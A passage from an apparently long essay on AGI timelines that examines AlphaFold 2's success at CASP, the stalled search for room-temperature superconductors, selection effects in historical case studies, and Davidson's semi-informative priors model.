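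Predicting a protein's final shape is also a different task from explaining how the chain folds into it. Researchers have successfully simulated the physics of folding only for small proteins, of roughly ten to eighty amino acids. AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape without simulating the folding process.

### A blind test every two years

Anyone who already knows a protein's shape can adjust a method until it gives the right answer. To rule this out, researchers set up a contest in 1994 called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose unpublished shapes experimenters have just measured or will soon measure. Entrants receive the sequences and usually have about three weeks to send in predictions, which independent assessors then compare with the measured shapes.

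The assessors' main score since 1998 has been the global distance test, or GDT (Li, Schaeffer and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models*, examine how precise it is). They lay the predicted shape over the measured one and check how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its proper place. The distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The definition in *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* comes to this:

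GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 Å of the right position, and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 Å. If a prediction places 50% of the atoms within 1 Å, 70% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and 98% within 8 Å, its score is 77.

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University who designs prediction programs, gives a rough guide to interpreting the scores. Random guesses score about 20, a prediction with roughly the right overall layout about 50, and one with an accurate layout about 70. Above 90, the small details are also right, and above 95, the remaining differences are within experimental error.

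The hardest targets are proteins that don't detectably resemble any known structure. The best results on them went like this:

| Contest | Best median GDT on hard targets |
|---|---|
| About 2002 to 2012 | Almost no improvement |
| 2016 | about 40 |
| 2018 | 58.9 (AlphaFold) |
| 2020 | 87 (AlphaFold 2) |

Across all 97 targets in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 and made the best prediction for 88. Excluding the worst-fitting 5% of each protein, its typical error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best entrant. It was also accurate on proteins outside that year's selection. When Jumper and colleagues tested it on more than 3,000 newly published proteins with no close relative among those it had learned from, its typical error was 1.46 Å.

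### What the specialists expected

The first AlphaFold had already shocked specialists. AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) described its gain as roughly two contests' worth of progress in one, but noted that academic groups had made about as large an advance between 2014 and 2016 without newspaper coverage. AlQuraishi thought that if progress continued at the new pace, researchers might be able to predict the overall layout of most proteins in about four years, but he saw no real reason to expect this without new conceptual breakthroughs.

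He expected to wait until the late 2020s for the fine details. He did not publish that forecast until 2020, after it had failed. When he heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he assumed its median score was about 80. After learning the real figure, he wrote, "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid."

So one of the best-informed people in the field expected the breakthrough to take about ten years, and it took two. He also predicted in 2018 that the typical error would fall to 4 Å by 2022, and that forecast held up much better. The second-best team of 2020 was about where it implied. He judged the field's usual pace well but missed the breakthrough because its date depended on the fastest team.

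Crudely extending the recent trend would have come closer. The best score on hard targets rose by about 19 points between 2016 and 2018, and another 19-point rise would have put it at 78 in 2020, not far short of the actual 87. Two data points were not good grounds for trusting the trend, especially since a much longer trend in fusion had stopped. Still, the first AlphaFold was a public sign, two years before the main result, that something had changed.

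CASP's organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains, and AlQuraishi thought that most people at the meeting agreed. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who had helped to assess the entries, called the result an "astonishing breakthrough" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). AlQuraishi wrote that the core of his field had been "blown to pieces". He also noticed that the people with the most to lose were the most ready to accept the result, while scientists further from the subject were more divided. The blind test and outside judges left little room for the disbelief that the Wrights had met in Paris.

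### Structures, relatives and chips

AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where experimenters have deposited structures since 1971. The archive held about 175,000 structures by 2021. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, built a copy of AlphaFold 2 and trained it on random samples to find out how much of this data it needed. Early in training, the copy did almost as well with 10,000 protein chains, less than 8% of the full set, as it did with all of them.

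Trained on only 1,000 chains, it scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well predicted distances between nearby atoms match the real ones. The first AlphaFold, trained on over 100,000 chains, had a median score of 0.62 at the 2018 contest. The comparison is rough because the two programs were tested on different proteins, but it suggests that the new design helped about as much as a hundredfold increase in data would have.

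The archive passed 10,000 entries by 2000, so a shortage of structures can't fully explain the wait after that. But the early entries were less varied than a random sample of today's, and variety matters. Ahdritz and colleagues got worse results from training on about 6,400 chains that covered a tenth of the known fold types than from training on 5,000 chosen at random.

The program also compares each protein with related proteins from other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded chain, a mutation in one often goes along with a compensating mutation in the other. Two positions that keep changing together are therefore probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain. Researchers needed many related sequences to detect this pattern, and cheap DNA sequencing supplied them. One database that DeepMind's team used contained 2.2 billion sequences, some from organisms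 in soil and seawater.

Jumper and colleagues reran the program on the 2020 targets with some of these sequences left out, a kind of test engineers call an ablation. Leaving out the large database lowered the average GDT by 0.4, leaving out a second one, also rich in environmental samples, lowered it by 0.7, and leaving out both lowered it by 6.1. The databases overlapped, so each could make up for the loss of the other. Someone who tested them only one at a time would have concluded that neither mattered much.

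Even then, accuracy hardly changed for most proteins, though it fell by more than 20 points for a few. Accuracy dropped sharply only for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives, and having more than 100 improved it little further.

Hardware is the easiest ingredient to overrate. Training AlphaFold 2 took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's specialised AI chips, which AlQuraishi considered a lot by academic standards but unsurprising for the problem. Ahdritz's team reached about 90% of the final accuracy in 1,500 processor-hours, or two months on a single graphics processor. Many university laboratories could have paid for that, but they would have found it harder to pay for all the designs that didn't work. AlQuraishi thought DeepMind would probably not have found even the simple ideas behind the first AlphaFold if its team had been unable to try alternatives so quickly.

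### The design of the network

By 2018 most programs worked in two stages. A neural network predicted which amino acids were close together, and a separate program then folded the chain to fit. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* (Senior, Evans and colleagues) describes how the first AlphaFold improved on this by predicting distances between pairs of amino acids. But the predicted distances could contradict one another, and the network could not learn from errors in the folding stage.

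AlphaFold 2 uses a single network to predict a protein's shape from related sequences, so training can adjust every part of the network to reduce errors in the final atom positions. The network keeps two tables. The first has a row for each related protein and a column for each position in the chain. The second has an entry for every pair of positions, which stores information about how they are placed relative to each other. The tables pass through 48 blocks, each of which uses both tables to update the other.

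The updates to the second table work in triangles. If amino acid A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. DeepMind's team arranged the connections so that information about any two sides of a triangle reaches the third. The network learned how to use this information, rather than having the rule programmed in. The last part of the network converts the tables into positions in space, treating each amino acid as a loose piece that it can move and rotate. The whole network then takes its output as a new starting point and repeats the process up to three times, which the team called recycling.

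Much of this relies on attention, a technique that lets a network learn which parts of its input should influence which others. Researchers developed attention for machine translation, and in 2017 it became the basis of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Attention suits proteins because amino acids at opposite ends of a chain may end up side by side when the protein folds.

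Jumper and colleagues concluded from their ablations that many different mechanisms contributed to AlphaFold's accuracy. For example, either of two ways of updating the triangles was enough for good predictions, though using both was better.

AlQuraishi's first guess shows how hard it was, even for a specialist who had just seen the results, to tell which components of AlphaFold 2 mattered most. In December 2020, before DeepMind had published the details, he ranked what he took to be the four main components by importance. Third was a form of attention that works directly on positions in three-dimensional space, similar to something his own group had been developing for two years. DeepMind's full paper came out the next summer, and its ablations showed that AlphaFold 2 did nearly as well without this attention, as long as it kept recycling. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), AlQuraishi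 called this result the most "mind-blowing" part of DeepMind's paper and estimated that the network contained enough new ideas for six or seven good papers.

### Was there a missing ingredient?

*Starting at Go*, a later history of the problem, calls machine learning "the final and most important ingredient". That is true of machine learning in a broad sense, but by 2020 biologists had been using neural networks for a quarter of a century. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* dates the first successful program to 1996, and that program predicted only local features such as helices.

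The retraining experiments point to a narrower explanation, the design of the network. AlphaFold 2 did about as well with 1,000 protein chains as its predecessor had with a hundred times more, so the field lacked a method rather than structures. But that method combined several parts, and no single part that anyone has tested accounts for most of the gain. If AGI's missing ingredient also has several parts, LeCun and Hassabis may each be right about one of them, and a laboratory that finds only one may see only a modest improvement.

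The length of the wait depends on where one starts counting:

| Starting point | Year | Wait until AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anfinsen's refolding experiment | 1961 | 59 years |
| First CASP | 1994 | 26 years |
| First useful methods based on paired mutations | about 2011 | 9 years |
| First clear success with deep neural networks | 2016 | 4 years |
| The Transformer | 2017 | 3 years |

For most of the fifty years that people worked on protein structure prediction before AlphaFold 2, nobody could have built it, because the data on related protein sequences, the chips and the attention technique it needed did not exist. People who describe a fifty-year-old problem that was solved overnight are counting those years too. The seventy years spent on AI are an equally poor guide to AGI unless we know whether the conditions it needs are now in place.

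AlQuraishi thinks academic researchers would have needed at least five or six more years to get as far without DeepMind, though he first said ten and a friend said two. He partly blamed CASP, because groups tended to keep their methods secret until each contest was over. Before the 2018 contest, one academic group had learned to predict distances and another had a better folding program, and he believed the two together might have rivalled the first AlphaFold. Physicists before 1938 likewise had the findings they needed to recognize fission but had not combined them.

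Once DeepMind had shown that the problem was solvable, others caught up fast. In July 2021 David Baker's group at the University of Washington published *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, which describes a program that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The group had explored related designs after hearing DeepMind outline AlphaFold 2 at the contest.

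### How much "solved" covered

The announcement claimed less than many headlines did. According to the press note reproduced in IUCr's *DeepMind and CASP14*, AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on about two thirds of the targets, and all the targets were single proteins or parts of them. Many proteins work in complexes with other molecules.

AlQuraishi defended the word "solved", with limits. He thought the program could predict the shape of an ordinary single chain to within 3 or 4 Å more than 90% of the time, given a list of related sequences. He considered most of the remaining problems to be engineering, which may take enormous effort but where experts know what a solution requires. They lack that knowledge for a scientific problem, so the answer may take "a year, a decade, or a century". The clear exception was the process by which a chain folds, which had puzzled Levinthal and which AlQuraishi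 still considered a scientific problem.

He and his co-authors later added further qualifications. AlphaFold 2 was trained mostly on the structures of crystallized proteins, so it predicts a protein's likely shape in a crystal, which may differ from its shape in a living cell. Some proteins switch between several shapes, and others, called disordered proteins, never settle into one. Bouatta and colleagues compare the program to a powerful new laboratory instrument, which can give the right structure without explaining it.

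*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2024 contest, the best prediction for every single-chain target had the right overall fold. It calls the problem "nearly solved" and describes the progress since 2022 as subtle. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released as a web service when the contest began, helped mainly because it estimated the reliability of its own predictions better. Most groups were still poor at picking out their best prediction.

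One of the failures involved part of a virus protein. The experimenters had cut the natural chain short, and the loose end appears to have folded back and joined a neighbouring sheet. Most entrants predicted the long helix expected in the uncut protein. This suggests that the programs have learned what natural proteins tend to look like, but cannot reliably work out how altering one changes its structure. Yuan and colleagues think AlphaFold must also have learned some of the physics, because it can predict the structures of a small share of natural proteins without any related sequences.

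Working out the structures of protein complexes has taken longer than AlQuraishi expected. In 2020 he predicted that going from single chains to complexes would be easier than solving single chains had been. He may still be right about the effort involved, but many complexes remained hard to predict four years later.

*Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* lists new categories for RNA, proteins bound to small molecules, and sets of alternative shapes. RNA is a chain molecule like a protein, but the Protein Data Bank contains only 1,664 RNA structures. The title of *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16* calls the predictions reliable for local helices and "speculative" for assemblies of several molecules. AlphaFold 2's design works surprisingly well when trained on 1,000 protein chains, but it only reaches the standard of 2018. Getting from there to a score of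 90 seems to take both the design and a large archive of structures.

### What the case can show about AGI

Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Jumper and Baker, drew on AlphaFold in his Nobel lecture to conjecture that a learning algorithm on an ordinary computer could efficiently model any pattern found in nature. He started from Levinthal's puzzle, that proteins fold in seconds despite the huge number of possible arrangements. He reasoned that the problem must have a structure that makes fast folding possible, and that a neural network can learn this structure instead of searching blindly.

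If the conjecture is right and covers what brains do, AGI should be possible on ordinary computers. But we would still not know which algorithm it needs or how long it will take to find. Hassabis thinks AGI may need another breakthrough or two, so he does not treat AlphaFold as proof that current methods are enough.

He has also explained why DeepMind chose this problem. He looks for problems with a huge number of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. Bouatta and colleagues give nearly the same list for Go, and note that protein structure prediction is unusual in biology for having such a clear measure. DeepMind picked the problem because it suited the company's methods, so its quick success is a poor guide to how fast those methods will solve problems chosen for other reasons.

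What AGI research most obviously lacks, compared with protein structure prediction, is a clear measure of success. DeepMind's engineers could automatically compare predicted shapes with measured ones millions of times, adjusting the network after each comparison. An outside body then scored the result on a scale the field had used for over twenty years. The engineers also had a public archive of correct answers, which experimenters had spent half a century assembling for other purposes. Nobody has collected anything comparable for a task such as running a company well over several years.

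AlphaFold also differs from the other three cases because it is itself an AI breakthrough. That makes it more relevant, since it shows directly what neural networks can do, but it is not independent of the other evidence about AI. Suppose someone starts with even odds that AGI will arrive within ten years, and thinks the recent progress of language models is three times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't. Their odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. If they then count AlphaFold as separate evidence of the same strength, their odds become 9 to 1, or 90%. But AlphaFold 2 and the language models both rely on attention and on the same general advances in deep learning, so someone who has already counted those advances should end up much closer to 75%.

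## Room-temperature superconductivity and the searches left out

People who argue about AGI from history seldom mention the search for a room-temperature superconductor. It is a useful check on the four familiar cases because two physicists made a breakthrough in 1986, but the search has still not succeeded.

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance. The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911, when he found that mercury loses its resistance below 4.2 K. The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, or −273 °C, so room temperature is about 293 K. Every superconductor has a critical temperature, above which it behaves like an ordinary material. Engineers therefore have to keep superconducting magnets and cables very cold, which is expensive and awkward. A material that superconducts at room temperature would remove that problem. Pickett's *Design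 for a Room Temperature Superconductor* dates this goal to about 1964, when William Little and Vitaly Ginzburg began writing about it.

### A ceiling near 30 K

In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained how superconductivity works in metals. An electron passing through a metal attracts the positively charged ions around it. The ions move slowly, so the electron has gone by the time they bunch together, and their extra positive charge attracts a second electron. The two electrons form a pair, and pairs can flow without the collisions that cause resistance. Heat breaks the pairs up. In its simplest form, the theory gives

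T = 1.13 × θ × e^(−1/λ)

Here T is the critical temperature, θ measures how fast the ions vibrate (expressed as a temperature), and λ is how strongly the vibrations bind the electrons together. If θ is 300 K, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.4 raises T from about 12 K to about 28 K. But physicists could not keep raising λ, because materials with very strong binding tend to change their structure or stop conducting.

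*The Maximum $T_c$ of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure* (Gao, 2025) reports that physicists in the 1960s and 1970s thought the maximum critical temperature was probably 30 to 40 K. They had little experimental reason to doubt this. The record took 62 years to rise by 19 K, reaching 23.2 K in 1973, and then stayed there for over a decade.

Bernd Matthias, who had helped discover the best superconductors of the time, was as pessimistic as anyone. In Invention & Technology's *Understanding Superconductivity*, the physicist McKelvey recalls asking him in the early 1970s when they might see a superconductor that worked at 77 K, the boiling point of nitrogen, or even at room temperature. "We're unlikely to see forty Kelvins during our lifetimes," Matthias replied. He died in 1980, six years before anyone found a superconductor that worked at 40 K.

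### The copper oxides

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller made the breakthrough at IBM's laboratory near Zurich. In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides* (1987), they explained that they had turned away from metal compounds because the record temperature for superconductivity had not risen since 1973. They began searching among oxides in 1983.

Bednorz and Müller spent about two years on nickel oxides without success. By 1985 they were wondering whether they had entered "a blind alley", and they thought the project probably survived only because they got better access to equipment. Late that year Bednorz read a French article about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. He made samples within a day, then put off measuring them because IBM's director of research was visiting. In January 1986 he saw the resistance of one sample fall by half at 11 K. Within two weeks he and Müller had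 made the drop start at 35 K.

The French chemists had come close to the same discovery. Physics Today's *Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen* reported in April 1987 that they had studied these oxides at temperatures down to 77 K. But they were interested in catalysts, and their recipe made a compound that does not superconduct. Bednorz and Müller meant to make the same compound, but their method happened to produce a different one that superconducts.

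Other physicists took little notice at first because they had heard many such claims that nobody could repeat. The American Physical Society counts no citations of the discovery paper in 1986 and more than a thousand in 1987. A confirmation from Tokyo in December 1986 changed their minds. By the end of that month, three groups had replaced the barium with strontium and reached 40 K. In February 1987, a team led by Paul Chu at the University of Houston announced 92 K in an oxide of yttrium, barium and copper. At that temperature, engineers could use liquid nitrogen as a coolant instead of liquid helium, which costs far more.

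Researchers at Bell Communications Research had already made five samples of the material, an yttrium-barium-copper oxide, on 3 January, but earlier magnetic tests on an yttrium oxide had led them to think it was not a superconductor. They measured the samples' resistance on 25 February, after hearing the news, and two superconducted at 91 K.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* equates the jump from 35 K to 93 K with 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record had been rising by 0.41 K a year, then rose 58 K in one year.

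The old temperature ceiling was less wrong than it looks. Gao gives 39 K as the record at ordinary pressure for a conventional superconductor, one that works through vibrating ions. The pessimists were roughly right about the mechanism they understood, but a different kind of material made their forecast irrelevant. Rutherford's remark about atomic power was similarly right about protons, but neutrons made it irrelevant.

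### Forty years later

The record continued to rise quickly for a few years and then almost stopped:

| Year | Material | Critical temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 K | Ordinary |
| 1973 | Niobium-germanium | 23.2 K | Ordinary |
| 1986 | Barium-lanthanum-copper oxide | 35 K | Ordinary |
| 1987 | Yttrium-barium-copper oxide | 93 K | Ordinary |
| 1993 | Mercury-barium-calcium-copper oxide | 133 K | Ordinary |
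| 2026 | The same compound, specially treated | 151 K | Ordinary |
| 2015 | Hydrogen sulphide | 203 K | 150 GPa |
| 2019 | Lanthanum hydride | 250 K | about 180 GPa |
| 2025 | Lanthanum-scandium hydride (claimed) | 298 K | 260 GPa |

AI Impacts gives the rate after the breakthrough as 5.7 K a year. At that rate, the record at ordinary pressure would have risen from 133 K in 1993 to room temperature in about 2021. It actually rose by 18 K in the 33 years after 1993, or 0.55 K a year, which is close to the rate before 1986. AI Impacts' trend data end in 1993, so they don't include the slowdown.

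Chu's group set the current record in March 2026, almost forty years after its first success. Dumé (2026) described the method in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature*. The researchers squeezed the compound at 10 to 30 gigapascals (GPa; one GPa is about 10,000 times atmospheric pressure), cooled it to 4.2 K and suddenly released the pressure, which trapped the atoms in an arrangement that otherwise needs high pressure. The samples were less than a tenth of a millimetre across. They lasted at least three days at 77 K, but they degrade above 200 K, so they could not survive at room temperature. The size of the advance also depends on the baseline, because *A mechanism for nonmonotonic $T_{c,max}(n)$ in multilayer cuprates* (2026) gives the previous record as 138 K, set in 2001. The new record is still about 140 degrees short of room temperature, according to SciTechDaily's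 *Scientists smash superconductivity record at normal pressure*.

Progress has been slow partly because there is no agreed explanation of how the copper oxides work. McRae (2026), in *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors*, reported new evidence that a puzzling state of their electrons competes with superconductivity, though it may have looked like a step towards it. Pickett argued that without a theory of the mechanism, nobody can deliberately design a better material of this kind. Bednorz and Müller found their compound through a hunch, a lucky recipe and an article about something else, which is hard to repeat.

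Physicists had more success where they did have a theory. In the formula above, the critical temperature rises with the speed of the vibrations, and light atoms vibrate faster than heavy ones. On an equally stiff spring, a hydrogen atom would vibrate nearly ten times as fast as a niobium atom, which has more than 90 times its mass. The hard part was finding hydrides (compounds of hydrogen with other elements) with the right structure. Progress was slow for decades until researchers learned to predict crystal structures by computer.

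Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*. Their calculations picked out a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen, which they then made between two diamonds. They report that it superconducts at up to 298 K (25 °C) under about 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure. The resistance fell to zero in two of their pressure cells, and magnetic fields lowered the critical temperature, as they should in a superconductor. But the samples were too small for the other standard test, which is to show directly that the material expels a magnetic field.

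If other laboratories confirm this, someone has already made a room-temperature superconductor, but nobody can use it outside a diamond press. Gao found no physical law against room-temperature superconductivity at ordinary pressure but judged it "extremely unlikely" for conventional superconductors. McKelvey pointed out in the 1980s that a superconductor can carry no useful current at its critical temperature, so he thought practical room-temperature devices would need a material with a critical temperature of around 400 K.

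### Claims that failed

The field's history is a reason to be cautious about any new record. Ranga Dias's group at the University of Rochester announced a room-temperature superconductor in *Nature* in 2020, at very high pressure, and another in 2023, at a pressure much closer to normal. *Direct Validation of Superconductivity through Contact-Free Detection of Persistent Supercurrents* (2026) lists both papers as retracted. *Nature* retracted the first almost two years after publishing it.

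Researchers refuted the most famous claim much faster. In July 2023 a small company in Seoul announced that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, superconducted at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to 400 K, according to TechSpot. Its evidence included a tenfold drop in resistivity at 104.8 °C. Nature's *How science sleuths showed LK-99 isn't a superconductor* (2023) recounts that the chemist Prashant Jain recognised this as the temperature at which copper sulphide, an impurity left over from the recipe, changes structure. On 14 August a German laboratory reported that pure LK-99 is an insulator. By then dozens of groups had tried to repeat the original result, as the University of Illinois (2023) noted. TechCrunch's *It's official* declared the matter closed less than a month after the claim appeared.

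LK-99 was easy to make, so anyone with a furnace could check it, whereas few laboratories can study a speck of hydride at 260 GPa. A claim to have built AGI could be harder to check than either superconductivity claim if only one company had the system and people disagreed about how to test it.

### A breakthrough is not the finish line

The copper oxides were a breakthrough. They superconducted above a temperature limit that many experts believed in, and materials of this family now carry the current in SPARC's magnets. But in 1987 nobody could tell from the discovery how much higher the temperatures would go. McKelvey thought that room temperature "may be within our reach", which was a reasonable hope after the record had risen by about 100 K in two years.

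Someone who finds a missing ingredient for AGI could be in the same position. A working world model or a method of continual learning might produce several years of rapid improvement and then reach its own limit, with something else still missing. A forecaster who believes one idea is missing should therefore allow for the chance that a second is missing too.

No known material superconducts at room temperature and ordinary pressure, and such a material may not exist. The comparison is therefore unfair to AGI in one respect, since the human brain already shows that general intelligence is possible. The plateau in superconductors may reflect a natural limit, but a plateau in AI below human ability would need another explanation.

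### How cases reach the list

People who add room-temperature superconductivity to the list because it hasn't been achieved are choosing a case by its outcome, as are people who choose flight because it succeeded. Four selection effects of this kind distort arguments from famous cases.

People remember successful searches and forget abandoned ones, so the success rate among famous searches is much higher than among all searches. We know about Bednorz and Müller's two years with nickel oxides only because they later won a Nobel Prize. If the project had ended in 1985, as it nearly did, hardly anyone would have heard of it. Little's idea of a superconducting polymer never led to a room-temperature superconductor, and few people outside physics know of it. Some abandoned searches may also have been sound, as physicists have since found superconductors among other nickel oxides.

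People also repeat wrong pessimistic forecasts more often than correct forecasts. Matthias's forty kelvins makes a good story. Alex Braginsky of Westinghouse told Physics Today that he and his colleagues had been "quite sure" they couldn't raise the temperature much further in the niobium-germanium family, and nobody repeats the remark, because they were right. Philip Anderson, a theorist at Princeton, said on 3 February 1987 that 100 K might be realistic for the new oxides. His excellent forecast came two weeks before the public heard of the 92 K result, and it is just as obscure.

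A third distortion comes from choosing the start date after the ending is known. Rowell (1991), in *High-Temperature Superconductivity*, observed that one can date the discovery of superconductivity in oxides to 1964, 1986 or 1987, depending on whether one wants the first oxide to superconduct at all, the first above 20 K or the first above 77 K. The choice changes the length of the search:

| Search begins | Wait for 77 K (reached in 1987) | Wait for room temperature at ordinary pressure |
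|---|---|---|
| 1911, first superconductor | 76 years | 115 years so far |
| 1964, first superconducting oxide | 23 years | 62 years so far |
| 1986, first copper oxide superconductor | 1 year | 40 years so far |

In 1964, nobody could have known that finding an oxide that superconducts at a fraction of a kelvin would later be counted as the start of a search. Whoever writes the history of AGI after it arrives will also be able to choose the starting date in hindsight. If the decisive idea turns out to date from 2017, the search will look short, and researchers from earlier decades will seem to have been working on something else.

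Finally, cases with a single dramatic moment draw attention away from gradual ones. In the late 1980s McKelvey listed solar panels among technologies that people had promoted almost as heavily as superconductors but that had "failed in the marketplace". Solar panels then became cheap over several decades, with no single day comparable to that of the flights at Kitty Hawk. They are at least as important as many famous inventions, but people rarely use them as a model for AGI.

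Even researchers who collect cases systematically may start with the dramatic ones. *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu, 2015) reported that AI Impacts was offering $50 to $500 for good examples of abrupt technological progress, and that it had begun with nuclear weapons and superconductors. By 2020 it had examined 37 trends and found ten large jumps, as *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported. Looking for jumps was a sensible way to find out whether they happen, but it probably made the share found, ten out of 37, higher than the share among technologies in general.

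### Picking the Wrights in 1900

These effects lead to an objection to the whole argument from flight. In 1900 many people were trying to build flying machines, and nobody could have known that two bicycle makers from Ohio would succeed. We listen to Wilbur's gloomy forecast because we know how close he was. A randomly chosen inventor in 1900 who doubted his machine would ever fly would most likely have been right. Similarly, few people looking for the next great superconductor in 1985 would have expected it to come from two IBM researchers who were working on oxides part-time and had found nothing.

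The objection succeeds against anyone who uses the Wrights to estimate the odds of a breakthrough, but their case also has a more modest use. The argument that AGI must be far off because the people who know most about it say so assumes that whenever well-informed insiders call a goal remote, it is remote. A few genuine counterexamples refute that assumption, however people found them. Wilbur in 1901, Szilard on the day before the fission paper and Matthias in the 1970s all qualify. Wilbur's example is the best supported because he reported it himself, while Matthias's depends on McKelvey's memory.

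Expert pessimism can be evidence without being proof. Suppose insiders call a goal remote 90% of the time when it is more than ten years away, and 60% of the time when it is closer. Their saying so multiplies the odds that the goal is close by 60/90, which lowers a starting estimate of 50% to 40%. If they called close goals remote only 9% of the time, the same remark would lower that estimate to about 9%. A collection of quotations from experts who were wrong shows that this error rate is above zero, but not whether it is 9% or 60%.

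It also matters who counts as an insider. Someone who improves one narrow kind of AI system may have thought little about general intelligence, just as an engineer who built good engines in 1900 might never have thought about how to balance an aircraft. That is a reason to give more weight to people who work directly on AGI, but optimists are more likely to choose that work, as O hEigeartaigh suggested about the AI companies.

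Some people conclude that we should study the technology instead of historical cases, which can help predict how powerful it will be but may not help predict when it will arrive. In the 1930s, measurements of nuclear masses were a far better guide to the power of a nuclear weapon than the history of explosives was, but they didn't help predict when someone would discover that uranium splits. The argument about AGI's missing ingredient is mostly about timing.

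Selecting famous cases doesn't weaken conclusions about what can happen, because one well-documented case is enough to support each conclusion, no matter how many other searches went differently. A goal can be close when a leading insider thinks it is remote, people looking for something else can find the missing piece, and a real breakthrough can still leave the goal decades away. But the famous cases aren't enough to estimate how often experts are wrong, how long a search usually takes, or what share of breakthroughs reach the original goal. That would take a list of searches compiled without regard to how they ended.

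## What larger samples of technologies say about timing

The larger collections of past technologies that people use to forecast AGI are also incomplete lists of searches, because they leave out failures or favour dramatic successes. But they contain enough cases to estimate how much those gaps matter. People use some of them to estimate how long AGI will take, and others to ask whether anyone would foresee it.

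### Davidson's model of repeated trials

In 2021, Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* forecast AGI while ignoring almost everything people know about AI. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began with a conference at Dartmouth College. Each year this person hears only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by 2036. His definition of AGI also requires the AI to do the work for no more money than a human would.

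He started from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed beforehand that every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 64 years of failure to build AGI, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance over the sixteen years to 2036.

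Davidson rejected that result, because by the same rule the Dartmouth researchers should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The rule's results also depend on the length of a trial. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

He replaced Laplace's initial 50% with a first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of serious effort, which the forecaster has to choose. If we write it as 1/X, the record starts with one imaginary success and X − 1 imaginary failures. After n real years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(X + n). The chance of failing for m more years is

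(X + n − 1)/(X + n) × (X + n)/(X + n + 1) × … × (X + n + m − 2)/(X + n + m − 1)

The top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the one before, which leaves (X − 1 + n)/(X − 1 + n + m). The chance of success within m years is therefore

m ÷ (X − 1 + n + m)

With X = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, this gives 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2%, which matches Davidson's figure for AGI by 2036.

The formula also gives a median wait of X − 1 + n years, which grows by a year with every year of failure. This is because Davidson's forecaster doesn't know the odds of success and takes each failure as a sign that they are worse than they seemed. A forecaster who knew that fusion had a one-in-thirty chance each year would always predict the same wait. After seventy years of failure, the median wait is more than seventy years for any choice of X.

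The number of imaginary successes controls how quickly the forecaster learns. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a forecaster starts with a chance of 1 in 100 and sees a hundred failures. With one imaginary success, the number Davidson mostly used, the chance falls to 1 in 200, but with ten it falls only to 1 in 110.

### Four reference classes

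Most of the forecast depends on the first-trial probability. Davidson looked for it in four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative he thought it was |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
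| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

He listed 11 examples of the first class, with a median completion time of 75 years. He argued that science has a very good record of reaching its central aims, so it would be odd to give a well-funded field almost no chance of success after a century.

The second class is a check on the method. Davidson assumed that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies, and he expected fewer than one to arrive every two decades. If the model gave each technology a high chance of arriving in a given decade, it would predict several arrivals per decade.

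Davidson used the third class to put a number on the common objection that AGI would change the world too much to be realistic. He assumed that two transformative developments have happened so far and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI is only one possible transformative development, so its chance must be lower. But he admitted that few past developments, and possibly none, had an impact comparable to AGI's.

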